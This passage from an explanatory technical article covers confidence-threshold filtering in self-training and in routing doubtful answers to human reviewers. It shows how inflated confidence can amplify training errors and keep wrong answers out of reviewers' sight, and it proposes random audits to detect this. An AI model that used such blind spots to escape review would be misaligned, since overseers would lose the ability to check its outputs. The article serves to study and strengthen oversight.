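Confidence can also determine which answers a model is trained on next. In a typical second round, the model answers new questions, software keeps the answers above a confidence threshold, and the model is trained on them as if they were correct.

With the 1,000 answers from the earlier example, a threshold of 0.9 originally keeps 600 answers, of which 5% are wrong. After training raises the confidences to 0.99 and 0.93, the same threshold keeps all 1,000, of which 19% are wrong. Keeping the top 600 by rank brings the error rate back to 5%, because training hasn't changed the order. If all the confidences are equal, a random 600 will contain about 19% errors. In the worst case, the 190 wrong answers have the highest confidence, so the top 600 include all of them and the error rate rises to 32%, which is worse than keeping everything.

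Training on errors that pass a confidence filter makes the model more confident in them, so they pass the next filter more easily. Wang and colleagues saw a related cycle within single runs of majority-vote training. The majority answers became steadily less accurate before performance dropped sharply. Training stayed stable when the researchers removed wrong majority answers, so a good filter can break the cycle, but theirs needed an answer key to identify the errors.

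Filtering by agreement among samples is weakest after a first round of majority-vote training. If the model's most common answer is wrong, this training can make nearly all samples agree on it, and the filter will keep it. The filter can still remove many errors that occur only because the sample was too small, since the votes in those cases are often scattered.

In Lin and colleagues' Llama runs, where right answers lost an early majority, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the majority answer was still changing, but only 3.3% after the majority answer had settled. A filter that favoured agreement would tend to select the later, worse labels.

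Their method partly does the opposite by sometimes skipping training on a question if its majority answer used to change often and now has very high agreement. Used alone, this rule raised the model's average accuracy on four sets of problems from 24.1% to 26.8%, so the history of the votes contains information beyond the final level of agreement.

### Sending only doubtful cases to people

Human oversight often relies on the same kind of threshold. The system acts when its confidence is high and asks a person when it is low. Xie and colleagues mention this use, as does Hathidara, but their experiments measure retrieval and task success without human reviewers.

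In the original example, people check 400 of 1,000 answers. After training raises the model's confidence above 0.9 for both groups, they check none. A manager who watched only the number of referrals could not tell whether the model had become more reliable or just more confident.

Partial inflation can be harder to notice. Suppose training lifts the upper group from 0.95 to 0.99 and 300 of the 400 less certain answers from 0.6 to 0.93, but leaves the other 100 at 0.6. Reviewers check those 100 and find that 60 are right, which matches their confidence, so the model looks perfectly calibrated to them. But the system accepts the other 900 answers, and 150 of those are wrong.

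The reviewers label only low-confidence cases, so their labels can't reveal this problem. Refitting the temperature on those labels wouldn't help either, because confidence already matches accuracy in those cases.

Checking a random sample of accepted answers would reveal the problem. A sample of 100 would contain about five errors under the original rule and about 17 after the partial inflation. If the team investigated whenever it found ten or more errors, it would catch the problem 98% of the time, with a 3% chance of a false alarm under the original rule. The labels from these checks could also help set a new threshold, as long as confidence was still lower on the wrong answers.
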